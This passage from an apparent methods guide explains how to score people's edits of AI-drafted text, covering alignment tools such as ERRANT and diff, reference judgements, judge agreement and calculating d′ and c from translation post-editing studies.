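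Edits can move text further when the draft is a whole document. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 clinical notes that AI had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. Clinicians turned long paragraphs into numbered plans and moved surgical history into its own labelled section. A comparison limited to the original section would show that history as deleted.

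Copying from another document creates a similar problem. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had four accounting experts each edit 200 AI answers with an expert answer at hand. They propose an edit distance based on a compression method that splits a text into phrases, each the longest that repeats earlier text. The distance is the number of phrases in the draft and final version together minus the number in the draft alone, so moving a paragraph adds very little.

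Devatine and Abraham's compression distance correlated at 0.81 with editing time when they added the expert answer to the draft before comparing, so that copied passages counted as repetition. The correlation was 0.59 for Levenshtein distance, the standard form of edit distance, and 0.28 for TER. Compression distance estimates effort well, but it gives one number for a whole text and doesn't align the draft with the edited version. A scorer could still use it to find heavily rearranged drafts, which would have a high Levenshtein distance but a low compression distance.

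### Grouping changes into edits with ERRANT

In grammar correction, by contrast, teachers want to see each edit separately. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) introduced ERRANT, a toolkit that extracts the edits between an original sentence and its corrected version and labels each by type. Its alignment method comes from *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments* (Felice, Bryant and Briscoe, 2016).

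Plain edit distance charges the same for every substitution. If an editor changes "wide spread propaganda" to "widespread publicity", it is just as cheap to pair "spread" with "publicity" as to pair "propaganda" with "publicity". Felice and colleagues make the cost of a substitution depend on how different the words are:

- 0.499 if the words don't share a dictionary form or a close derivation;
- 0.25 if they are different parts of speech but both content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs), and 0.5 for other differences in part of speech;
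- between 0 and 1 for the proportion of characters that differ.

The total penalty for pairing two words is always below 2, the penalty for one deletion plus one insertion, so the method pairs words where it can. It also counts a run of words that reappears in a different order as one reordering, such as when "only can" becomes "can only".

The program then uses ten rules to group neighbouring changes into edits. For example, when "wide spread" becomes "widespread", the program joins the replacement of "wide" and the deletion of "spread" into one edit, because only a space has changed. Changing "On the other hand" to "In addition" also counts as one edit. An unchanged word always ends an edit. In the trial sentence, five unchanged words separate the new year from the old one, so no rule can join them. The program doesn't treat the change as a reordering either, because the year itself changed.

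The method scored an F1 of 78% to 85% on four datasets when its edits were compared with edits people had marked in learners' sentences. F1 combines the share of the method's edits that match a human edit with the share of human edits that the method finds, and a match requires the same boundaries. Most of the matches were single-word edits. F1 was only 26% to 60% for edits involving several words, which is discouraging for using the method on heavily edited drafts.

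Merging considerably affects the number of edits. On one of the data sets, keeping every change separate produced 1,612 edits that no human had marked and missed 659 that humans had. Merging all neighbouring changes produced 653 such unmarked edits and missed 1,180. Using the ten rules produced 591 and missed 590.

These figures matter less for unit-by-unit scoring than for grammar correction, provided the scorer divides the draft into units first. The scorer then uses ERRANT only to find changed words and checks every unit that contains one, so merging two edits doesn't merge the units they touch. Still, the scorer should run all editors' versions through the same program with the same settings. Bryant and colleagues give the example of "have eating" corrected to "has eaten", which one annotator may mark as one edit and another as two. They therefore process both sides of any comparison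 automatically. Five researchers rated at least 95% of ERRANT's type labels as good or acceptable, but Bryant and colleagues had told them to ignore the edit boundaries, so the ratings aren't evidence that the alignment is right.

### Comparing code line by line

Diff tools, which compare code line by line, typically look for the largest set of lines that appear in both files in the same order. They mark the remaining lines of the old file as deleted and those of the new file as inserted.

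If an editor moves a twelve-line function from the top of a long file to the bottom, the diff shows twelve deletions and twelve insertions, even though only the order of the lines has changed. A scorer who relied on the diff might count twelve correct lines as spoiled. Reformatting causes the same problem, since a line no longer matches its old version if the editor adds four spaces to it or splits it over three lines.

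The simplest way to handle reformatting is to run the same automatic formatter over both versions before comparing them. Many diff tools can ignore spaces, but this is risky in Python, where indentation determines which instructions belong to a loop. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, can show moved lines in a different colour. Someone still has to check that the new position is harmless, because a program may fail if a line that sets a variable comes after the line that uses it.

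The same kind of comparison also works on ordinary text, using words instead of lines. Guo and colleagues applied the Myers algorithm, a common diff method, to 314 note sections and found 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. They then expanded each change to include the complete sentences around it, which gave 713 passages for human coders to read. A scorer can similarly use a program to find the changed text, then read it in context.

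### Matching by meaning

After a thorough rewrite, shared words don't reliably show which of the draft's claims remain. The scorer can instead search the whole final version for any passage on the same point as each draft claim, then mark the claim as kept, contradicted or absent. The trial sentence claims that the trial enrolled 240 adults and that enrollment took place in 2019. The final version keeps the first claim and contradicts the second, so the scorer counts one change. That agrees with common sense, whereas edit distance gave four edits and TER gave three.

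Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, matched draft and final sentences by meaning after 13 climate scientists had edited an AI-drafted report on Atlantic Ocean currents. A match could link one draft sentence to several final ones, or several to one. Most of the AI's content survived, but the scientists more than doubled the length of the drafted sections and so contributed 58.3% of the final report.

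Buck and colleagues count a match when the final sentence expresses a theme or concept from the draft sentence. That is reasonable for measuring who contributed what, but it would match "enrolled in 2019" with "enrolled in 2021" without recording that the year changed. For unit scores, the scorer can use a shared theme only to find the matching passage, and must then compare the details.

Some edits change a claim without contradicting it. Guo and colleagues found clinicians changing "due to" to "likely due to". The edited sentence keeps the same topic and cause but is less certain, so it may be right even if the original was wrong. The scorer should record such a claim as altered and pass both versions to the judge.

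A language model can do the matching, and for large collections it may be the only affordable way. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used one to extract "atomic edits" from 30,000 pairs of drafted and edited clinical notes. They define an atomic edit as the smallest change that reflects a single intention of the clinician. If a clinician corrects a diagnosis and adjusts the treatment plan to fit, the model should report one edit, even if the two changes are paragraphs apart.

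This is convenient for studying why people edit, but the intention is a guess. Guo and colleagues could not determine the reason for an edit without the audio, the screen or the clinician's own account. Atomic edits, like changed blocks of code, can't serve as the units for scoring.

There seems to be no published error rate for sorting draft claims into kept, contradicted and absent after human editing. In the closest check, nurse practitioners reviewed 25 simulated edits for Jeong and colleagues and found all of them reasonable. These came from lists of edits that a model had already extracted, so the check could not reveal any edits the model had missed. Guo and colleagues report moderate agreement among their eight coders (kappa 0.568, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the coders were classifying the subject of each edit, such as medication or symptoms. Each project therefore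 has to measure its own error rate until better figures exist.

### Split, merged, moved and deleted units

A unit in the draft need not have exactly one counterpart in the final version. The scorer can handle the usual cases as follows:

- If the editor splits a unit over several sentences, read them together and give the unit one outcome. It is right only if all of its parts are right.
- If the editor merges several units into one sentence, look for each unit separately. A merged sentence can contain a hit and a miss.
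- If the editor moves a unit, treat it as kept as long as it means the same in its new place. Moving "take two tablets" from the instructions for adults to those for children makes a right unit wrong.
- If the editor deletes a wrong unit, count a hit when the text is complete without it. When the reader needs the information, count a failed repair, since the editor has replaced an error with a gap.
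- If the editor deletes a right unit, count a false alarm when the reader needs the information and a harmless edit otherwise.

If there is a checklist of required content, it settles whether a deletion was correct. Otherwise, whoever makes the reference judgement has to decide whether the reader needs the deleted information, preferably without knowing who deleted it.

The scorer should separately list content in the edited version that matches nothing in the draft, and count any false additions per draft. There may be many such additions. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in their collection contained at least one clinical edit that the model's input did not support. Many of these edits may have been correct, because the clinicians knew things that were not in the recording.

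### Text regenerated by a new prompt

Many people edit by asking the AI to shorten a section or make it more formal, and the model rewrites every sentence. Buck and colleagues found that the scientists used AI-generated revisions three times as often as manual ones. Comparing the first draft with the final version then credits the person with changes the model made.

Suppose the editor of another twenty-claim draft, also with four errors, asks the AI to make the text friendlier. The new version also corrects two of the errors but makes one correct claim wrong. The editor then repairs the two remaining original errors and overlooks the new one. Comparing the first draft with the final version credits the editor with four hits out of four and one false alarm out of sixteen. But the editor actually repaired two of the three errors in the regenerated text and spoiled none of its seventeen correct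 claims.

If the software keeps earlier versions, the scorer can treat the regenerated text as a new draft, divide it into units and score only the manual editing that followed. This takes a lot of work because the scorer has to judge every unit afresh, but it is the only way to get a hit rate for the person alone. The scorer can instead compare the first draft with the final version and report the result as the joint performance of the person and the AI.

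When someone instructs the model that "the trial enrolled patients in 2021, not 2019", the person has found the error and supplied the correction, and the model only makes the change. The scorer can credit that hit to the person. If the instruction is "check the dates", the model finds whatever errors it corrects. If nobody saved the prompts and intermediate versions, the scorer can't tell these two cases apart and should leave the document out of any comparison between editors.

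### Keystroke logs and tracked changes

Comparing two texts shows only the net result. If an editor corrects 2019 to 2021 and then changes it back, the final version looks as if the editor had never touched the year. A keystroke log records each key press and its time, so it shows that the editor suspected the date and then lost confidence. The outcome is still a miss, because the reader gets the wrong year, but better attention wouldn't have helped this editor. Similarly, if the editor makes a correct claim wrong and then restores it, the outcome is still a correct rejection. A scorer who has logs can report these reversed edits separately.

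Tracked changes in a word processor are less complete. They usually show both a deletion and an insertion when the editor deletes a phrase and later retypes it, but usually show nothing when the editor undoes the deletion.

Logs also help with alignment. A record of cutting and pasting shows where a paragraph came from, and a record of prompts shows which text the AI regenerated. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) analyses 112 sessions in which people edited AI-written descriptions of video for blind viewers. The log included changes to when and how a description plays, which a comparison of the wording would miss. It also showed an average of 11.3 deletions per session with one drafting system and 1.1 with the other. But a log doesn't record why people made their changes, and 15 of the changes to playback had no basis in the video's sound.

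For short texts, the final version gives a fair idea of how much someone typed. Devatine and Abraham also analysed 1,047 machine-translated segments that five professional translators had edited in a program that logs keystrokes. Levenshtein distance correlated with the number of keystrokes at between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the translator. It correlated less strongly with editing time, at between 0.55 and 0.73.

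Finding an error and deciding what to do about it takes effort before anyone types. *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort* (Koponen, 2016) describes sentences that translators rated as demanding but changed relatively little. An editor may therefore have checked an unchanged unit carefully or paid it no attention at all. Long pauses in a log suggest that the editor was checking something, but they could also be interruptions.

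For the main score, the final version is enough, since hits and false alarms depend on what the reader receives.

### Finding alignment mistakes

Bad alignment often leaves visible traces:

| Sign | Likely cause | Effect on hits | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of deletions and insertions with similar wording | Moved or rewritten units | Too many, because surviving errors look deleted | Too many, because intact content looks deleted |
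| Nearly everything differs after a certain point | An added line has shifted all later pairs, or the format has changed | Too many | Too many |
| Claims marked absent although their names or figures appear in the final version | The program missed a rewritten passage | Too many if the error survived, too few if a correction now looks like a gap | Too many |
| Claims marked kept although a number, a name or the word "not" has changed | The program matched by topic | Too few, because repairs look like misses | Too few, because damage goes unnoticed |
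| Several draft units matched to one short sentence | Deleted units have taken a neighbour's match | Too few, because deleted errors seem to survive | Too few, because deleted content seems to survive |
| High overlap between documents on different subjects | Shared template text | Little effect | Rate too low, because the template adds right units |

Total counts of deletions and insertions are hard to interpret on their own. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 pairs of drafted and final note sections and counts 216,199 deleted sentences, 165,939 inserted ones and only 52,542 replaced ones. Clinicians do cut and add a great deal, but some of the deleted and inserted sentences may be rewrites that the program failed to pair. Someone would have to read a sample to find out how many.

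A scorer should remove template text before aligning the documents, because it can be a large part of them. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) examines a form that a professional completed from an AI draft. Of the ten-word sequences in the completed form, 26% also appeared in the blank one. After the form's own questions and instructions were removed, 7.9% of the AI's answer text had survived. This percentage counts only exact wording, so the share of claims that survived could be much higher.

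To measure the remaining mistakes, two people can align a sample of units by hand without seeing the program's results, settle their disagreements and compare their version with the program's. They should sample kept, contradicted and absent units separately, because most units in a random sample will be unchanged and easy. Even if 60 sampled units contain no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 5%, nearly as large as the bridge editor's whole false-alarm rate. It therefore makes sense to check every apparent false alarm by hand as well, since there are usually few and each has a large effect on d′.

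## Judging what each edit did

Alignment shows where each unit of the draft ended up, but not whether it was right before and after the editing. Someone other than the editor has to make these two reference judgements, using the same standard for both versions. A judge who checks the draft only for facts but the final version for facts and grammar will blame the editor for the AI's grammatical mistakes.

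### The possible outcomes

| In the draft | What the editor did | In the final version | Outcome | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Changed it | Right | Repair | Hit |
| Wrong | Changed it | Wrong | Failed repair | Miss |
| Wrong | Left it alone | Wrong | Overlooked error | Miss |
| Right | Left it alone | Right | Intact unit | Correct rejection |
| Right | Changed it | Right | Harmless edit | Correct rejection |
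| Right | Changed it | Wrong | Harmful edit | False alarm |
| Absent | Added it | Right | Sound addition | None, but it may fill an omission |
| Absent | Added it | Wrong | New error | None, reported per draft |

The main score depends on the two judgements, not on whether the editor changed the unit. Suppose a draft refers to "three reasons" but lists four. If the editor deletes the weakest reason, the word "three" becomes correct and counts as a hit, even though the editor didn't change it.

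Additions stay out of the main score because the draft has no units for them.

Failed repairs should be counted separately from overlooked errors because they often have a different cause. Koponen and Salmi (2015) provide an extreme case in *On the correctness of machine translation*. They gave 48 translation students Finnish machine translations of two English newspaper articles and asked them to correct the text without seeing the English. They then judged the meaning of each sentence before and after editing.

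The students edited 1,036 sentences. Of the 763 that originally had the wrong meaning, they corrected the meaning of 303 and left 460 wrong. Of the 273 that originally had the right meaning, they made 60 wrong. In another 310 cases, a student marked a sentence with the wrong meaning as unintelligible and left it unedited. Students marked such a sentence as needing no correction in only nine cases. In most of the misses, therefore, the students could see that something was wrong but had no English text from which to correct it. The figures don't show how often they suspected the meaning in particular, since nearly all the sentences also contained language errors.

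### Judging the draft before the edits

The judge should label the draft before opening any edited version. A judge who sees that an editor changed a date from 1932 to 1934 will probably look up the date, but may not look up the length of a bridge, which nobody changed. The judge then finds the errors that editors repaired but overlooks many of those they missed, so the hit rate comes out too high.

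Judging the draft first also gives every editor the same list of errors. In her doctoral thesis, *Translating the post-editor*, de Almeida (2013) instead classified the changes after each person had finished editing. Her 18 participants, eight working in French and ten in Brazilian Portuguese, were translators and translation students who corrected machine translations of 74 short passages from software documentation. The necessary changes each person made, plus those they missed, should add up to the number of errors in the draft. That total varies by editor, from 133 to 153 for the French draft and from 192 to 214 for the Portuguese draft.

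The draft was the same for everyone working in a language, so the difference comes from the counting. De Almeida explains that people can correct one problem in several ways and that a change can involve one or more words. She also counted overlapping corrections separately, so changing the Portuguese "utilizado" to "utilizadas" counts as two changes, one in number and one in gender.

A scorer can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

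1. Two judges independently label every unit of the draft as right, wrong or doubtful, using whatever sources they need.
2. They judge the final versions in random order, without the editors' names or any marks showing what changed.
3. They recheck the units that they had labelled right but that at least one editor changed. They mix these with an equal number of units that nobody changed, so that editing alone doesn't decide which units get a second look.

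An unchanged unit normally keeps its label from the draft, which saves a lot of work. Having each judge label a few of these units twice is still worthwhile, because it shows how consistent the judge is.

### Why the final version can't be the reference

The scoring needs judges because using the editor's own decisions as the truth would be circular. The bridge editor changed eight claims and left twelve alone. If every changed claim counts as wrong and every kept claim as right, the editor gets a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0. The correct date that the editor replaced with a wrong one counts as a hit, and the error that the editor overlooked counts as a correct rejection. Any other editor who changed some claims and kept others would get the same perfect score.

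The assumption also fails in practice. *skLEP* (2025), a set of tests for Slovak language models, used machine translations that a native speaker had partly corrected. Annotators examined 30 translations that the native speaker had corrected and 30 that had been left alone. They judged that 16 of the corrected translations had needed no correction, and that one of the uncorrected translations did need one because it began with a lowercase letter. In one case, the native speaker had made the text worse by repeating a word.

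Using another person's edited version as the reference removes the circularity but penalises correct repairs that are worded differently. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of machine translations with human corrections, compares language models' edits with those of professional linguists. It warns that a model making a few accurate edits can outscore one that finds more problems but doesn't correct them exactly as a human would. *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of translations from English into Sinhala, applies an especially strict rule, counting a model's edit as successful only if the result exactly matches the human version. By that rule, the language model Gemma succeeded in 4.0% of cases. Some of the edits counted as failures may have been good corrections.

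Exact matching is unreliable even for short phrases. In de Almeida's French material, three people corrected a mistranslation of "this happens" in three different ways, all of them right. A human edit can suggest a correct wording for a unit, but a judge still has to decide whether another wording is also correct.

### Sources of reference judgements

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
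|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Which units the researcher made wrong | Whether the rest of the draft is right, and whether real errors are equally hard to notice |
| Expert annotation | Whether almost any kind of unit is right, including tone and relevance | Errors that the experts miss and questions on which they differ |
| Source documents | Whether a unit agrees with the source | Whether the source is correct and complete |
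| Software tests | Whether the program does what the tests require | Behaviour that no test covers, and which line caused a failure |

To plant errors, the researcher takes a text that experts have checked and alters it, for example by changing an opening date from 1932 to 1923. The researcher then knows that the unit was wrong before the edit, but someone still has to judge whether it is right afterwards, since the editor may replace the date with another wrong one. If the researcher plants errors in an unchecked AI draft, the draft may contain errors of its own, and an editor who repairs one of those will seem to have changed a correct unit. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own, because a wrong date inserted by hand can clash with the rest of the text, whereas an AI that invents a figure may write a consistent paragraph around it.

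Checking edits against source documents works well for translations, summaries and reports on a known set of files. It works less well when the editor knows something the source doesn't contain, as clinicians often do when they correct AI-drafted notes. The judge should label information the editor adds this way "not in the source" instead of treating it as wrong.

Software tests are quick and repeatable, but they check a whole program or function rather than a single line. To find out what each edit did, the scorer can start from the final version, undo one edit at a time and rerun the tests. If a test that passed now fails, the edit was a repair. If a test that failed now passes, the edit did damage. If nothing changes, the edit was harmless or no test covers it. Two edits that work only together will both look like repairs, so the scorer should group the lines they affect. Tests that still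 fail with all the edits in place point to remaining errors, but a programmer has to trace them to particular lines. A test may also be too narrow and reject a correct solution its writer hadn't foreseen.

For most drafts, it makes sense to settle what you can with sources or tests and have experts judge the rest. Planting a few errors can then help check how thorough the experts are. If they find only 18 of 20, they have probably missed some real errors too, and the editor's true hit rate may be lower than the reported one.

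### A word-by-word count of corrected translations

The closest published model for the whole count comes from translation research. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) judged every word in five edited Finnish translations. The error rates are out of date because the translation systems have long since been replaced, but the method is still useful.

The five editors were students at the University of Helsinki, chosen from a group of 16 because English to Finnish was their main language pair. They corrected a translation of a BBC page that explained how readers could send in material. The page had 27 segments, or 385 English words, and three systems had each translated nine of the sentences. The students could see the English text but had no dictionary or other outside help. They took between 13 and 23 minutes.

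The task was "light" editing, which means correcting errors without polishing the style. The students were told to use as much of the machine translation as possible, give the correct meaning in correct grammar, and check for extra or missing information. They were to change sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear, and to follow Finnish rules of spelling and punctuation.

Koponen and Salmi found the changed words with HTER and corrected the results by hand. They judged whether each edited word was correct and whether the sentence had needed the edit to be understandable, grammatical and accurate. An edit is necessary when the word in the draft was wrong, so the two judgments together give the outcomes in the table above. They also looked for necessary edits that the students hadn't made.

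| Outcome | Words |
|---|---|
| Wrong word repaired | 377 |
| Failed repair | 20 |
| Wrong word left alone | 36 |
| Harmless edit | 235 |
| Harmful edit | 36 |
| Several changes to one word, only some of them necessary | 11 |
| Correct word left alone | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,715 |

The paper's discussion gives 35 wrong words left alone instead of 36, a difference too small to matter. Excluding the mixed cases, the students repaired 377 of 433 wrong words, or 87%. The counts are also enough to calculate d′.

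Many edits were unnecessary but harmless. Koponen and Salmi report in their conclusion that 38% of edits were unnecessary, which is 235 of the 620 edits that gave a correct result. Their abstract gives 34%, which is roughly 235 of all 679 edits. Adding the 36 harmful edits, which were also unnecessary, raises the share of all edits to 40%. Such percentages are therefore comparable between studies only if they include the same kinds of edits.

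Unnecessary edits take time, and the editor can introduce an error with each one. The students introduced an error in 13% of their unnecessary edits, while 5% of their necessary edits failed. Unnecessary deletions caused 15 of the new errors. Most of the students' deletions were harmless because they removed pronouns that are optional in Finnish, but a tenth removed information the reader needed.

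One failed repair involved the phrase "unless you ask us not to", which the machine translation had turned into something like "unless you ask us to be". All five students noticed the problem, and each corrected it differently. Four wrote versions that meant roughly "unless you forbid it" or "unless you ask us not to publish". The fifth, whom Koponen and Salmi call participant E, deleted one word too many and left the phrase ungrammatical.

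Participant B edited the most words, 169, and made the most harmful edits, 17. Participant E edited the fewest words, 89, and left 20 wrong words alone, more than half of the total for all five students. About 57 of E's edits were successful repairs, so E repaired at most 74% of the wrong words, compared with 87% for the whole group. E also made seven harmful edits, the second-highest number. E apparently had more trouble telling wrong words from right ones and was also less willing to change them.

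Koponen and Salmi's method needs some changes before it can score AI drafts. They counted 162 inserted words as units, although these words were not in the draft. Under this count, an editor gets three hits for filling a gap with three words but only one for filling it with a single word. Most of the insertions were necessary, and the necessary ones make up about a third of all necessary edits. Treating each gap as one omission and reporting omissions separately solves this problem.

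Koponen and Salmi also judged necessity themselves after seeing the edits. They both labelled the first student's edits and discussed their differences. For the remaining students, one labelled the edits and the other reviewed them. They acknowledge that this is partly subjective and plan to use independent evaluators in future. Their judgment that 1,000 of the unchanged words were correct matters as much as their judgments of the edits. If 2% of those words were actually wrong, the students' hit rate would fall from 87% to 83%.

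### Differences between editors in a larger study

De Almeida's 18 editors received broadly similar instructions: make all necessary corrections, avoid purely stylistic changes, and leave a passage alone if no improvement comes to mind quickly. They could search the internet and had two hours. She sorted what they did into four categories:

| Category | French | Portuguese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
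| Essential changes made | 993 | 1,657 | 2,650 |
| Essential changes missed | 178 | 392 | 570 |
| Preferential changes | 409 | 404 | 813 |
| New errors | 70 | 137 | 207 |

A change is essential if the sentence would be ungrammatical or inaccurate without it. This scoring method calls a preferential change a harmless edit.

De Almeida's editors missed 15% of the essential changes in French and 19% in Portuguese. Later papers often summarise the results as 11% to 15% essential changes missed, 16% to 25% preferential changes and about 5% new errors. These percentages aren't miss rates, because they are shares of everything in the table for a language, including changes that people made for taste. The table can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, because de Almeida didn't count the correct passages that people left alone. It also has no separate category for failed repairs.

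The individual results vary much more than the averages. One Portuguese editor made only 9 preferential changes and 7 new errors but missed 60 essential changes. Another missed only 14 but made 64 preferential changes and 22 new errors. These two editors could be equally skilled and differ only in how readily they made changes. A third made 58 preferential changes and 28 new errors and still missed 53 essential changes. Readiness to make changes can't explain this third result, because an editor who makes many changes should also catch more of the errors.

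De Almeida did nearly all the judging herself. She went through the whole classification three more times, at least a month apart, and two experienced translators checked about 5% of the passages. Repeating the work helps catch slips, but a judge who misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it every time.

### The same text with 33 students

*A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019) extended the 2017 study to 33 students. Each student edited output from neural, statistical and rule-based systems. The researchers rotated the systems between parts of the text so that every part appeared in all three versions.

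| | Neural | Statistical | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 992 | 1,009 | 667 |
| Failed repairs | 52 | 60 | 41 |
| Errors left alone | 49 | 56 | 80 |
| Harmless edits | 576 | 393 | 1,200 |
| Harmful edits | 47 | 37 | 64 |
| All edits | 1,667 | 1,499 | 1,972 |

The comparison of the three systems is also the clearest evidence against treating every edit as the correction of an error. The students changed the rule-based system's output most often, even though it had the fewest errors. Counting the errors they repaired, failed to repair and left alone, it had 788, against 1,093 for the neural system and 1,125 for the statistical one.

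Most of the extra edits arose because the rule-based system consistently translated "you" as a plural and included pronouns that Finnish usually omits. The resulting sentences were correct but stiff, and many students changed them. Koponen and colleagues suggest that when nearly everyone makes the same unnecessary change, the reason may be readability rather than personal preference. A scorer who sees this pattern should recheck the rule for what counts as right, because those units may have been wrong if the draft was supposed to read naturally.

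Unnecessary edits look less risky here than in the 2017 study. The students introduced an error in about 6% of them, close to the 5% of necessary edits that failed. The 13% in the earlier study came from only five people, and participant B made nearly half of the harmful edits.

Koponen and colleagues also improved the judging. All three researchers independently assessed one text from each of the three groups and discussed their differences. They then listed every solution they would accept for each word and some general rules, and two of them assessed each of the other 30 texts. Such a list makes it easier to judge all editors by the same standard, and would be especially useful for AI drafts, where a claim can have many acceptable wordings.

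### Measuring agreement between judges

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of units that two judges label the same way. In the 2019 study it averaged 95.34% for whether an edit was correct and 90.45% for whether it was necessary. These percentages include agreement by chance, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that correctness was easier to judge. About 94% of the edits were correct, so two people who each called a random 94% of them correct would agree on about 89%.

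Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Koponen and colleagues don't report kappa, but their totals allow a rough estimate if both judges used each label about as often as it appears in the final results. On that assumption, kappa is about 0.6 for correctness and about 0.8 for necessity, so the judges agreed better on necessity after allowing for chance. Chance agreement on necessity was only about 50% because its two labels were almost equally common.

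Rare labels cause the same problem when judges label drafts, because most units are right. Suppose two judges label 100 claims. Both call 88 right and both call 4 wrong. Each also calls 4 claims wrong that the other calls right. They agree on 92% of the claims, but kappa is only 0.46, and they agree on only 4 of the 12 claims that at least one of them called wrong. The 4-of-12 figure is especially useful for unit scores, because the hit rate depends entirely on which claims are wrong. A scorer should report it with the percentage and kappa, giving separate figures for the draft and the final version. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, suits data with more than two judges, missing labels or graded scales.

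Larger units tend to be harder to agree on because there is more to judge. For their 2015 study, Koponen and Salmi judged the meaning and language of whole sentences separately, and their first assessments matched for only 65% to 70% of the sentences. In about a tenth of the disagreements, one of them had overlooked a typing error. Some of the rest were real differences over whether a clumsy word choice was acceptable, poor language or a mistake in meaning.

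High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, because two judges who rely on the same outdated reference book will make the same mistakes. The scorer should calculate agreement before the judges discuss their differences, because afterwards it will be close to perfect whatever the quality of the original labels.

### Disputed units and matters of taste

Discussion and a third judge settle many disputes, but some remain. Suppose the judges of the bridge briefing can't agree on two of the sixteen claims counted as right, for instance whether it is accurate to call the bridge "a major landmark". The scorer can count such claims as right, count them as wrong, leave them out, or use graded labels, which here means counting each as half right and half wrong. The effect on d′ depends on what the editor did with them:

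| Treatment of the two claims | d′ if the editor reworded both and removed the doubt | d′ if the editor left both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Wrong | 2.43 | 1.47 |
| Left out | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Half right, half wrong | 2.34 | 1.75 |

Leaving out disputed units is simple and works well if there are few. If there are many, the score covers only the easy part of the draft, and the scorer should report how many units were left out. Graded labels keep all the units and can reflect how a larger panel split. If three of five judges call a claim wrong, it counts as 0.6 of a wrong unit and 0.4 of a right one. The scorer has to choose one treatment before seeing the results and use it for the main score. The others are still worth calculating. If one editor does better than another under all four, the disputes don't affect the comparison.

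A rule helps more than extra judges in settling matters of taste. A unit is right if it meets the stated requirements, even if the judge would have written it differently. O'Brien (2022) notes that what counts as an "essential" fix in translation editing may differ from one organisation to the next. In Koponen and Salmi's 2017 study, the machine translation rendered the same English word in two ways, both correct. They treated making the two consistent as unnecessary because the students were doing light editing of a general text. In a technical manual, where two terms might suggest two parts, they would have had good reason to count the change as a repair.

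A language model can help sort the edits. *Confident but Wrong* used GPT-5.2 to classify human edits as matters of accuracy, fluency or style. A scorer could use such labels to find likely matters of taste, but the labels can't replace the reference judgements. The accuracy category is meant for genuine translation errors, though an edit that changes a correct meaning to a wrong one could also end up there.

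Factual corrections can be difficult to distinguish from preference edits in personal writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit AI-written drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until the drafts sounded like their own writing. Many edits were pure preference, such as changing "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help". But people also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, and one person changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call".

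An automatic measure also rated the edited texts as less linguistically acceptable than the AI's drafts. The less acceptable edits brought the texts closer to the writer's own style, but a judge who went by grammar alone would count many of them as harmful. Some were probably typing errors, but others may have been what the writer wanted.

For texts like these, an outsider often can't know what is right. Baumler and colleagues asked people to list the details they wanted to include before the AI wrote anything, and a judge could check the facts against such a list. Style is harder to judge because only the writer can say what sounds right, and the writer is also the editor being scored. The scorer can ask people to mark their style changes, then report those separately without calling them right or wrong.

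## Calculating sensitivity and the tendency to edit

Once the judges have labelled every unit, only arithmetic remains. Koponen and Salmi's 2017 counts for five Finnish translation students suit this calculation because they include the words that the students left unchanged. Koponen and Salmi don't calculate d′ or c, so the scores below are calculated from their counts, leaving out the 11 words with several changes of which only some were necessary.

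### Three ways to score the same edits

Without those 11, there are 433 wrong words and 1,271 right ones. The students repaired 377 of the wrong words, so H is 0.871. They spoiled 36 of the right ones, so F is 0.028.

d′ = z(0.871) − z(0.028) = 1.130 − (−1.906) ≈ 3.04

c = −(1.130 − 1.906) / 2 ≈ 0.39

By this calculation, the students were good at telling wrong words from right ones and tended to leave words alone. The second conclusion is odd because they also changed 235 right words harmlessly. If every unnecessary edit counts as a false alarm, F rises to 271 out of 1,271, or 0.213, d′ falls to 1.92, and c falls to −0.17. The students then seem inclined to change words.

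| What counts as a hit | What counts as a false alarm | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word repaired | Right word spoiled | 0.871 | 0.028 | 3.04 | 0.39 |
| Wrong word repaired | Right word changed | 0.871 | 0.213 | 1.92 | −0.17 |
| Wrong word changed | Right word changed | 0.917 | 0.213 | 2.18 | −0.29 |

The sign of c is positive when the miss rate is larger than the false-alarm rate and negative when it is smaller. In the first two rows, the students' miss rate was 0.129 in both, but the false-alarm rate was 0.028 in one and 0.213 in the other, so c is positive in one and negative in the other. The bridge editor's c changes sign for the same reason. That editor changed five right claims but spoiled only one of them. Counting all five changes as false alarms, out of sixteen right claims, gives a d′ of 1.16 and a c of −0.09.

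Both versions are worth reporting because they describe different things. The first concerns the quality of the text the reader gets, which harmless edits don't reduce. The second concerns how freely the editor changes things, which matters to anyone paying for the editor's time. A positive c in the main score doesn't show that an editor was reluctant to edit, because an editor who rewords constantly but rarely makes the text worse may also have one.

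The scores also measure how editors differ. Participant E repaired at most 74% of the wrong words and spoiled seven of about 260 right ones, which gives a d′ of at most 2.6 and a c of at least 0.64. The whole group has a d′ of 3.04 and a c of 0.39.

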